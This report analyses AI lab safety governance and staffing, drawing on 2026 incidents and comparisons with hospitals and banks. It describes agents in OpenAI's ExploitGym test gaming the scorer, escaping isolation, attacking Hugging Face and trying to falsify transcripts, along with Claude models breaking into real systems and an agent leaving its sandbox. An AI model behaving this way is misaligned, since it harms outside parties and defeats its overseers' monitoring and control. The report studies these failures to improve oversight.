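The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so better checking of the test would have removed much of the reason for cheating.

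METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

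Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions online. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents looking for information about the scorer.

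### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, before the attack. The company admits that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The May observation may have mattered most, because the persistent model was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from its training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased over the course of training. Agents that succeeded this way sometimes earned a higher score, so training strengthened the behaviour. If the team that noticed the board in May had been able to stop or change the training, the model might have been less inclined to behave this way in July. In that case, an organisational weakness would have helped cause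 the technical fault as well as delay its discovery.

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. Their advice to let the test continue looks bad now, but they seem to have had no rule for when strange behaviour by a model required a halt.

On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They shut Artifactory down, fixed the vulnerability and reported it to the software's maker. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or grasp its importance. In Leveson's theory of accidents, this kind of lost feedback is a cause of failure.

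A longer stop might not have been enough. Staff closed the known route and resumed the tests on 7 July, but by the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. Staff had treated the episode as a security breach to repair, which did not change the agents' underlying behaviour. People who studied model behaviour might have recognised that the agents would keep trying. OpenAI draws a similar lesson, writing that such incidents don't fit the usual categories of safety or security and need specialists from several teams.

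This is the best evidence in this case that staffing had an effect, and it concerns the mix of specialists more than their number. OpenAI has not published how many people were on call. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, when most companies have fewer people working. OpenAI gives its key times in Coordinated Universal Time, so the first alert may have arrived on a Friday evening in California. An investigator should ask whether the responders could reach an alignment researcher on those days, and whether they tried.

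OpenAI's written rules also covered internal models only partially. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, two days after the agents first reached the internet, applied to released models but to internal ones only "in some cases". The older Preparedness Framework did commit OpenAI to halting development of a model that reached its Critical level without adequate safeguards. On 25 July, Fortune reported that outside experts thought the rogue models might already have reached that level. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the persistent model the same day, almost two weeks after the attack ended.

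Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Its admission that it missed warnings is fairly trustworthy, since it helps the company's critics. Its claim that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in favors the company and is harder to test. METR could not verify this claim because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, response and planned fixes from the investigation. METR's investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that it had disclosed any important removals there.

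METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in had influenced some drafting decisions.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description could reasonably apply to 1,200 agents organising a joint attack, but it is much harder to apply to agents leaving their isolation, which staff had seen in May and dealt with again on 5 July. The lawsuit could reveal records that METR had no authority to examine, especially the messages in which staff decided to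 let the tests continue in June and restart in July.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

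Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found, however, that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

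The two companies' failures are hard to compare. OpenAI's agents had to defeat several barriers to get out, whereas Anthropic had left its models connected. But OpenAI's staff had seen earlier escapes, and Anthropic's models had at least been told that their targets were not real. Anthropic could easily have prevented the incidents by testing, before every run, whether a machine inside the sandbox could reach an outside address. Assessing the models' alignment is useful for retraining them, but it does not explain why nobody ran this test or why the fault affected more than one evaluation.

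Other labs had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what in a model's training and surroundings led to the worst ones. Any one lab's staffing is less likely to be the explanation, because the accidents happened at four companies with quite different safety departments. All four were giving increasingly capable models tools for attacking computers and relied on isolation that somebody had to set up correctly.

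### The cases side by side

The table lists the five best-documented cases. It gives the date of disclosure where the company has not said how long a fault went unnoticed.

| Case | Technical fault | Check that could have caught it | Time to discovery | Organisational condition, and who named it | Evidence about staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reasoning | Scoring system saw reasoning in about 8% of episodes | Inspection of 100 grader inputs | Affected three models first | No clear owner, a guess by Redwood Research | Estimated repair of a couple of person-weeks |
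| OpenAI, reasoning | Faulty grader scored 1.5% of one model's attempts | Automatic scan of training runs | After the affected models' release | Lack of reliable preventive practices, according to Redwood Research | None known |
| Google, reasoning | Penalty for shortcuts reached the reasoning | Test of whether changed reasoning alters the score | Disclosed October 2026 | Accidental penalty, according to Dragan and Popa | None known |
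| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Agents left isolation and attacked outsiders | Monitoring of reasoning, with a rule for escalation | 12 days from the July escape, 55 from the first in May | Unclear escalation and decision rights, implied by OpenAI's planned reforms | Staff answered alerts, in unknown numbers |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | Test environment had internet access | Connection test before each run | Disclosed July to September 2026 | Misconfiguration, according to Anthropic | None known |

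The organisational conditions in the table mostly concern who was responsible for inspecting the graders, who had to be told about the message board and who could stop the test. Preventing the reasoning cases and the misconfigured tests would have taken little work. In the Hugging Face case, people responded to the alerts and understood much of what they saw.

These accounts do not show that staffing was adequate. The companies wrote most of them to explain technical faults, and had little reason to mention a vacant post or a refused request for staff. To an outsider, a staff shortage can also look like a failure to assign responsibility. If three people look after a hundred training environments, each will probably assume that somebody else has checked the grader. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know what the duties were at the time, who was responsible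 for each one and what that person's workload was.

### Why the July merger cannot explain the cluster

Most of the incidents involving OpenAI's misbehaving agents happened too early to have resulted from the July 2026 merger of its safety and research organisations, although critics have looked for a connection. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The message board, the first internet access and the June decision to let the test continue also came before the merger.

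A change in the models explains why so many cases date from spring 2026 better than earlier changes at OpenAI do. Those earlier changes, such as the spreading of its preparedness work across several teams in 2025, had been in place for about a year by May 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI described how a long-running model, told to post its results only on Slack, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub, as its task instructions had said. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up. The controls were adequate for those models, but OpenAI then trained a more persistent one and did not adjust them in time.

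The cluster may also partly reflect where OpenAI looked. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of past attempts for misbehaviour, and it may have searched the spring's training runs more closely than older ones. Cases from after July may still be under investigation, and publication can come months after an event. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

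The merger could still affect how OpenAI handles future cases. A fair comparison would take incidents reported internally before and after July and measure how long each report took to reach someone who could stop the run.

### Pauses and later reforms

OpenAI's first large response was to pause some of its training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI says a wider pause, covering both training and evaluation of its most capable models, ran from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

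During that second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had caused a lot of trouble in July, so the company seems to have applied that lesson to a product it wanted to sell. The account comes from OpenAI, but it is better evidence of staff influence than a delay with no stated objection would be.

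OpenAI also reversed the default for handling alerts. In June, a test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Under the rules in OpenAI's August report, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders no longer have to be sure that something is wrong, or be senior enough to take the blame for an unnecessary pause. OpenAI promised to define which teams must take part in a response and who may pause, isolate or restart a system.

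The escape on 20 September was an early test of these changes. Staff learned of it within minutes, whereas they had taken 12 days to recognise what followed the July escape. However, stopping the job took far longer than the 30 minutes the rule allowed for a decision. The faster shutdown system that OpenAI described in November addresses that delay.

METR reported in October that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Much of this monitoring relies on reading the chain of thought. Another accident with a grader would therefore be more harmful, because a model that had learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning might not trigger an alert.

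The reforms also make the size of the safety staff matter more than it did in June. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. If severe alerts arrived 50 times a day and each occupied two people for half an hour, they would take 350 hours of work a week, which requires about nine full-time staff even if the alerts are evenly spread. With fewer people, OpenAI would have to pause more training or let responders dismiss alerts after a quick look. The company is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert in time. With too few responders, it would then lose computing time rather than leave a dangerous test running.

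## Outside ratings, audits and required disclosures

Most of what the public knows about the labs' failures comes from the labs. Outsiders can score the safety rules that a company publishes, but they usually need the company's permission to find out whether staff follow them. Governments have begun to require some disclosure, though it covers procedures far more than staffing.

### Scoring the written rules

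SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has published the most detailed scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with practices adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The governance headings cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, the board, risk culture and openness, but not how many people do safety work.

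SaferAI gives a company 0% on a criterion that the company's framework never mentions, 50% for a decent but incomplete commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can look up the passage behind any score they dispute.

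The median company scored 18%. The table gives results for the five labs, with four of the governance criteria.

| Company | Overall | All governance | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
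| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Anthropic's score of 34% is measured against an ideal that, by SaferAI's own account, goes beyond current practice. It is not the share of its risks that Anthropic controls. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

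The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and copying the best commitments would give 75%. In risk analysis, copying the best commitments would give only 39%. Nobody yet knows how to quantify many of the risks from an AI model, but banks have had risk officers and auditors for decades. The governance gap seems to come more from failing to adopt known methods than from lacking them.

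The 54% probably somewhat overstates what companies already do, because picking the best of twelve scores also picks up errors in a company's favour. Suppose all twelve frameworks deserved 25% on some criterion, and a rater mistakenly gave 50% one time in ten. The chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.9^12 = 72%, so the best score would average 43%. Several people checked the scores, so real errors should be rarer than this. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in governance, where the best scores often reflect a body that exists at only one company.

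Anthropic's high score for a risk officer comes from its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and monitors whether the work gets enough resources. SaferAI could not tell whether this person was meant to make the decisions or check them, and in Schuett's scheme different people do those jobs. OpenAI scored 90% each for its board's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, but nothing for internal audit.

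Rankings also depend on what evidence the raters use. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because its framework makes more explicit promises. AI Lab Watch, a project that also looked at what companies had done, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company it ranked third.

### Promises that weakened

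Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both made some commitments vaguer without a clear explanation.

In February 2025, xAI committed in a draft safety framework to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. The August version dropped the testing commitment and specific capability thresholds, and said that xAI "may notify" the authorities. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

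Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at roughly twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. The new version of its safety framework referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three review councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already posed.

Several frameworks judge a company's standards against those of other companies. This can lower every company's standards, since each company's lapse becomes part of the baseline for the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has replied that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage if others ignore them.

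A company can weaken a safety document without weakening its practices. For example, it could tighten its internal reviews while its lawyers remove promises that someone might later sue over. Outsiders can't tell whether the practices have also weakened unless the company explains the change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic did explain a much larger change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. That version removed the company's commitment to pause development on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. SaferAI scored the earlier version.

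Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful lab paused, less careful ones would lead development, which could leave the world less safe. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the security standards for the most dangerous models without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports.

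Chris Painter, METR's policy director, welcomed the openness but told Time magazine that without firm thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that raises an alarm. Another objection is that the promise to pause mattered most in the situation Anthropic now cites, because such a promise is only useful if it holds when stopping is hard.

The old promise was already weaker than it sounded because it let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. The new version makes this reasoning explicit and extends it.

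Whether Anthropic was right depends largely on whether a single lab's pause would slow the field or only change who leads it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that a leading lab can stop some of its frontier work on its own for days or weeks. They are weak evidence about the open-ended pause that Anthropic was worried about, during which it could lose customers and staff. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. This fits the company's stated reasoning, but it also means the strongest safety measures now depend on an agreement that Anthropic cannot make alone.

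### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. An edition that Stelling and colleagues compared with their own work had 33 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The governance domain covers a company's legal structure, mission and treatment of whistleblowers.

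In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems smarter than people. The index does not separately grade the number of safety staff. The institute also surveys the companies about outside testing, internal use of new models and safety teams, but companies can leave the survey unanswered, as xAI did in 2026.

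Both the index and SaferAI placed Anthropic and OpenAI first. The raters relied on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If a company's framework describes a committee that rarely meets, both will probably give the company credit for it.

### What an audit could add

A rating of published promises, an audit of compliance and an audit of effectiveness can reach different verdicts on the same rule. OpenAI's August rule on severe alerts is a good example: staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A rater can confirm that the rule exists. An auditor could draw 60 severe alerts at random and check the logs. If staff had ignored the rule in 5% of cases, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

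1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

Even with perfect compliance, to judge whether 30 minutes is soon enough, an auditor would need to study how much damage an agent can do in that time.

Companies have promised little outside scrutiny. Anthropic's framework provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether staff had followed procedures. OpenAI's required outside checks of security controls, but not of whether the company followed the framework as a whole. All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. The Grok 4 release shows why outside checks on compliance matter, because xAI's framework promised to share test results, yet the company released the model without a model card.

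METR has probably had more access to frontier labs than any other independent group. The table compares some of its work with other outside reviews.

| Review | What the outsiders could examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | The model before release, its chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to written questions | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report |
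| METR on Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk, 2025 | A fuller version of the assessment than the public saw | Anthropic gathered most of the evidence |
| Redwood Research on OpenAI's grading errors, 2026 | Drafts of OpenAI's evidence | No independent access to the training runs |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Agents' transcripts, during six days on site | OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside its scope |
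| Four groups embedded at OpenAI, from late 2026 | Continuing work inside the company | OpenAI selected the groups |

In all five cases the lab decided whether to let the reviewers in, and it could decline to invite them back. Altman has promised evaluators continuing access like an employee's, but METR could not enforce that promise. A group that writes a harsh report risks losing the access that makes its reports useful. METR admitted feeling this pressure in the Hugging Face case.

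A lab would find it harder to dismiss an auditor who had a fixed-term contract, a scope the lab couldn't narrow after problems appeared, and the right to publish findings once the lab had removed real secrets. It would also help if the lab did not choose its own auditor.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an organisation that could take over part of that choice. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump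 administration. The companies now hope to launch it themselves by early 2027.

According to 华尔街见闻, the planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. Certification would make it harder for a lab to hire a friendly but unqualified auditor, and common incident rules would make the labs' records easier to compare. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Meta and most developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round.

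The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The new authority has no announced enforcement powers, and no government agency supervises it. If a lab can leave when it dislikes a finding, certified auditors will depend on the lab's goodwill, much as METR does now.

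The people involved may also be too close to one another. The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, whose organisation might need certification, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Some candidates had not yet been approached. Few people understand frontier models well enough for the job, and most of them have worked with the labs, so the body will need strict rules about when members must recuse themselves.

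### What the law requires

No law or agreement described here requires a lab to publish how many safety staff it has. The European Union comes closest to regulating staffing. Companies can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Code requires signatories' management to oversee whether the people responsible for severe risks have appropriate "human resources", money, information and computing power.

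| Rule | What it requires of governance | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Clear responsibilities, appropriate resources and a "healthy risk culture" | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, Senate Bill 53, since January 2026 | A public framework that covers "internal governance practices" | Up to $1 million per violation |
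| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public framework, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and review by a board committee | Voluntary |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code's examples of a healthy culture include giving risk assessors enough independence and having staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. An official could ask a lab how many evaluators it has and why it considers that enough, and outsiders might never learn the answer. The European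 Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, a power METR lacks.

California's law makes changes to safety frameworks more visible by requiring large developers to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A revision like Google DeepMind's would now need a stated reason, though the law doesn't require it to be a good one. The law also allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, which gives lawyers a motive to weaken commitments by replacing "will" with "may". Before releasing a new frontier model, the largest developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they may report that they used none.

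California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If a model broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody, the incident would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

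Federal rules are mostly voluntary. An order of June 2026 invited labs to give security agencies early access to their models but gave the agencies no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security. The administration also kept its framework for testing models private, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling". Secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results against the standard.

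All five labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that supporters called it "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open.

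Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for technical controls should be in place by 31 January, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

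The pledge could matter most at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and has had hardly any safety staff. But the published deadlines do not specify how large the safety team must be, what it may stop or whom it reports to, so two people without access to training runs might satisfy the pledge.

### High scores and known failures

The labs with higher scores do not have visibly fewer failures. Anthropic and OpenAI led both ratings, but models from both broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Models from Google and Meta, which had middling or low scores, did the same. xAI scored lowest of the five labs in SaferAI's study and has no publicly known break-in of this kind, though Grok's sexualised images probably harmed more people than any of the break-ins did.

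Five companies are too few to show whether labs with higher scores have better safety records. Five labs can be ranked in 120 possible orders, so a ranking by score would exactly match a ranking by safety record by chance once in 120 times. Allowing one pair of neighbours to swap places raises this to five in 120, or about 4%. Any looser match would be weak evidence. The most capable models can also do the most damage, and their makers face the most pressure to publish detailed rules, so good ratings and serious incidents could occur together.

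OpenAI's separate scores are more informative than its total. Its board committee and advisory group each scored 90%, but neither prevented the events of July 2026. OpenAI scored zero for internal auditors, who might have noticed that staff's warnings were not reaching the leaders responsible for incident response. This is only one case, but it suggests that a committee's good score is weak evidence that it hears bad news.

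Differences in disclosure distort the comparison further. Suppose one lab has 12 serious incidents in a year, detects 10 and publishes 8, while another has 40, detects 8 and publishes 2. The first lab looks four times as dangerous, although the second had more than three times as many incidents. Raters give credit for openness, so the first lab will also tend to score higher. Higher scores could therefore correlate with more published incidents even if good governance prevents many incidents.

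Mandatory reporting would help reveal incidents that labs detect but don't disclose. In October the White House task force told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Few governments are ready to make much use of such reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

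A reporting rule cannot reveal what a lab never noticed. An auditor could estimate that number by searching the same set of transcripts separately. If the lab had found 20 incidents and the auditor found 15, with 10 on both lists, the auditor would have caught half of the lab's 20. Assuming that the auditor caught half of all incidents too, the total would be about 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 25 incidents, so both searches would have missed about five. The number missed would be higher if both used similar monitoring tools and overlooked the same behaviour. With estimates like this from every lab, a regulator could compare how many incidents each lab had and how many it missed, without penalising the lab that looked hardest.

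## Studies of staffing and risk oversight in other industries

No AI lab has published a controlled test of whether adding safety staff reduces failures. The best measurements come from hospitals and banks, which are numerous and keep good records of deaths and losses. Official accident inquiries cover only one organisation at a time, but their investigators can often get internal records and trace a failure to a budget cut or a reviewer who lacked authority.

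### Nurses and hospital deaths

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) covered 422,730 patients aged 50 or over who had common operations at 300 hospitals. Researchers asked 26,516 nurses how many patients and nurses had been on their ward during the last shift, then averaged the answers for each hospital. The averages ranged from 3.4 to 17.9 patients per nurse. With each additional patient per nurse, the odds that a surgical patient would die in hospital within 30 days were 7% higher (margin of error 3% to 11%). About 13 in every 1,000 patients died, so one more patient per nurse corresponds to roughly one more death per 1,000.

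When the analysis adjusted only for country, an additional patient per nurse made almost no difference to the death rate. The 7% figure appeared only when it also adjusted for each patient's age, operation and other illnesses, and for the size and type of hospital. Hospitals that treat sicker patients probably employ more nurses, which would hide the nurses' benefit in a simple comparison. Norwegian hospitals averaged 5.2 patients per nurse and Spanish ones 12.7, yet the death rate was slightly higher in Norway.

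Anyone comparing AI labs would face the same problem, because a lab with more dangerous models has more reason to hire safety staff. The hospital researchers could adjust for 43 types of surgery and 17 other illnesses, but nobody has a comparable list to adjust for the danger of each lab's models.

Nurses' education mattered about as much as their number. Patients' odds of death were 7% lower where the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was ten percentage points higher. This supports the objection that headcount alone is a poor measure of a safety team's abilities.

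Aiken and colleagues measured staffing only once, so they could not show that hiring nurses saves lives. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better surgeons. In *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023) warned that studies of a single profession might overestimate its effect for this kind of reason, and they examined several staff groups together. A study that counts a lab's alignment researchers but ignores its security engineers might likewise overestimate the researchers' effect.

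A law in Queensland, Australia, allowed a stronger test. From July 2016, it required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse by day and seven at night on adult medical and surgical wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others before the law and two years after it, using records of about 489,000 patients. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals that had to comply and rose by 7% in the others, although the rise could have been due to chance.

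The useful figure is the gap between the two changes:

0.89 ÷ 1.07 = 0.83

The odds of death at the 27 hospitals were therefore about 17% lower than if those hospitals had followed the same trend as the rest. If the two groups' errors are independent, the published margins of error imply a reduction of between 7% and 26%.

Most of the improvement in staffing was in the hospitals covered by the law, and the odds of death were 7% lower for each patient fewer per nurse. This closely matches the European result, although three researchers worked on both studies. The presentation *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the law prevented 145 deaths. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

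The government chose which hospitals the law covered, so the two groups differed from the start. Hospitals under the law had about 5,300 patients each in the first round of data, compared with 3,200 at the others. Only 32% of nurses answered the first survey and 27% the second, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough answers for a reliable measure of staffing. The death records did not depend on the surveys, so the low response casts more doubt on staffing as the explanation for the fall in deaths than on the fall itself.

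Studies with other designs also link better staffing to lower mortality, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* followed 626,313 admissions and compared each ward's staffing with that ward's own average, which removes many permanent differences between hospitals. Each understaffed day early in a patient's stay raised the risk of death by 8%. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of eight Catalan hospitals, found that the risk of death was 59% lower among patients who received more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed. Average coverage was only 65.5%, so the study compared very different levels of staffing, and the large difference in mortality probably also reflects other differences between the patients.

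The hospital evidence applies best to the AI lab jobs that most resemble nursing, such as answering alerts about misbehaving agents and investigating and banning abusive users. Staff in these jobs handle a stream of urgent cases and can miss things when there are too many. A lab could measure alerts per responder much as Aiken and colleagues measured patients per nurse. The comparison is weaker for most AI safety staff, who check or study a model that other people are building. A nurse who notices that a patient is getting worse can usually do something about it, while these staff help only if somebody acts on their work. The hospital studies therefore give good reason to expect that overloading responders and investigators is dangerous, but they are almost no help in deciding how many alignment researchers a lab needs.

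### Risk managers at banks before 2008

Risk managers at banks are a closer match for AI safety staff. They check colleagues who make money for the company by taking risks and who often know more about the product.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in its final form in 2013, examined 72 American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets. They combined six facts about each bank into an index of the strength and independence of its risk management:

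- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The index mostly measures the standing of risk officers, on the theory that they can't restrain traders who are paid much more than they are. None of its components is a count of staff.

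Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between banks, had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk here means the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days. If an ordinary bank's shares lost 10% on such days, the higher-scoring bank's would have lost about 8.9%. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

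A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and employ a powerful risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in how banks behaved after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks with the worst losses that year had weaker risk management afterwards and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, so their habits seem to have persisted despite the losses.

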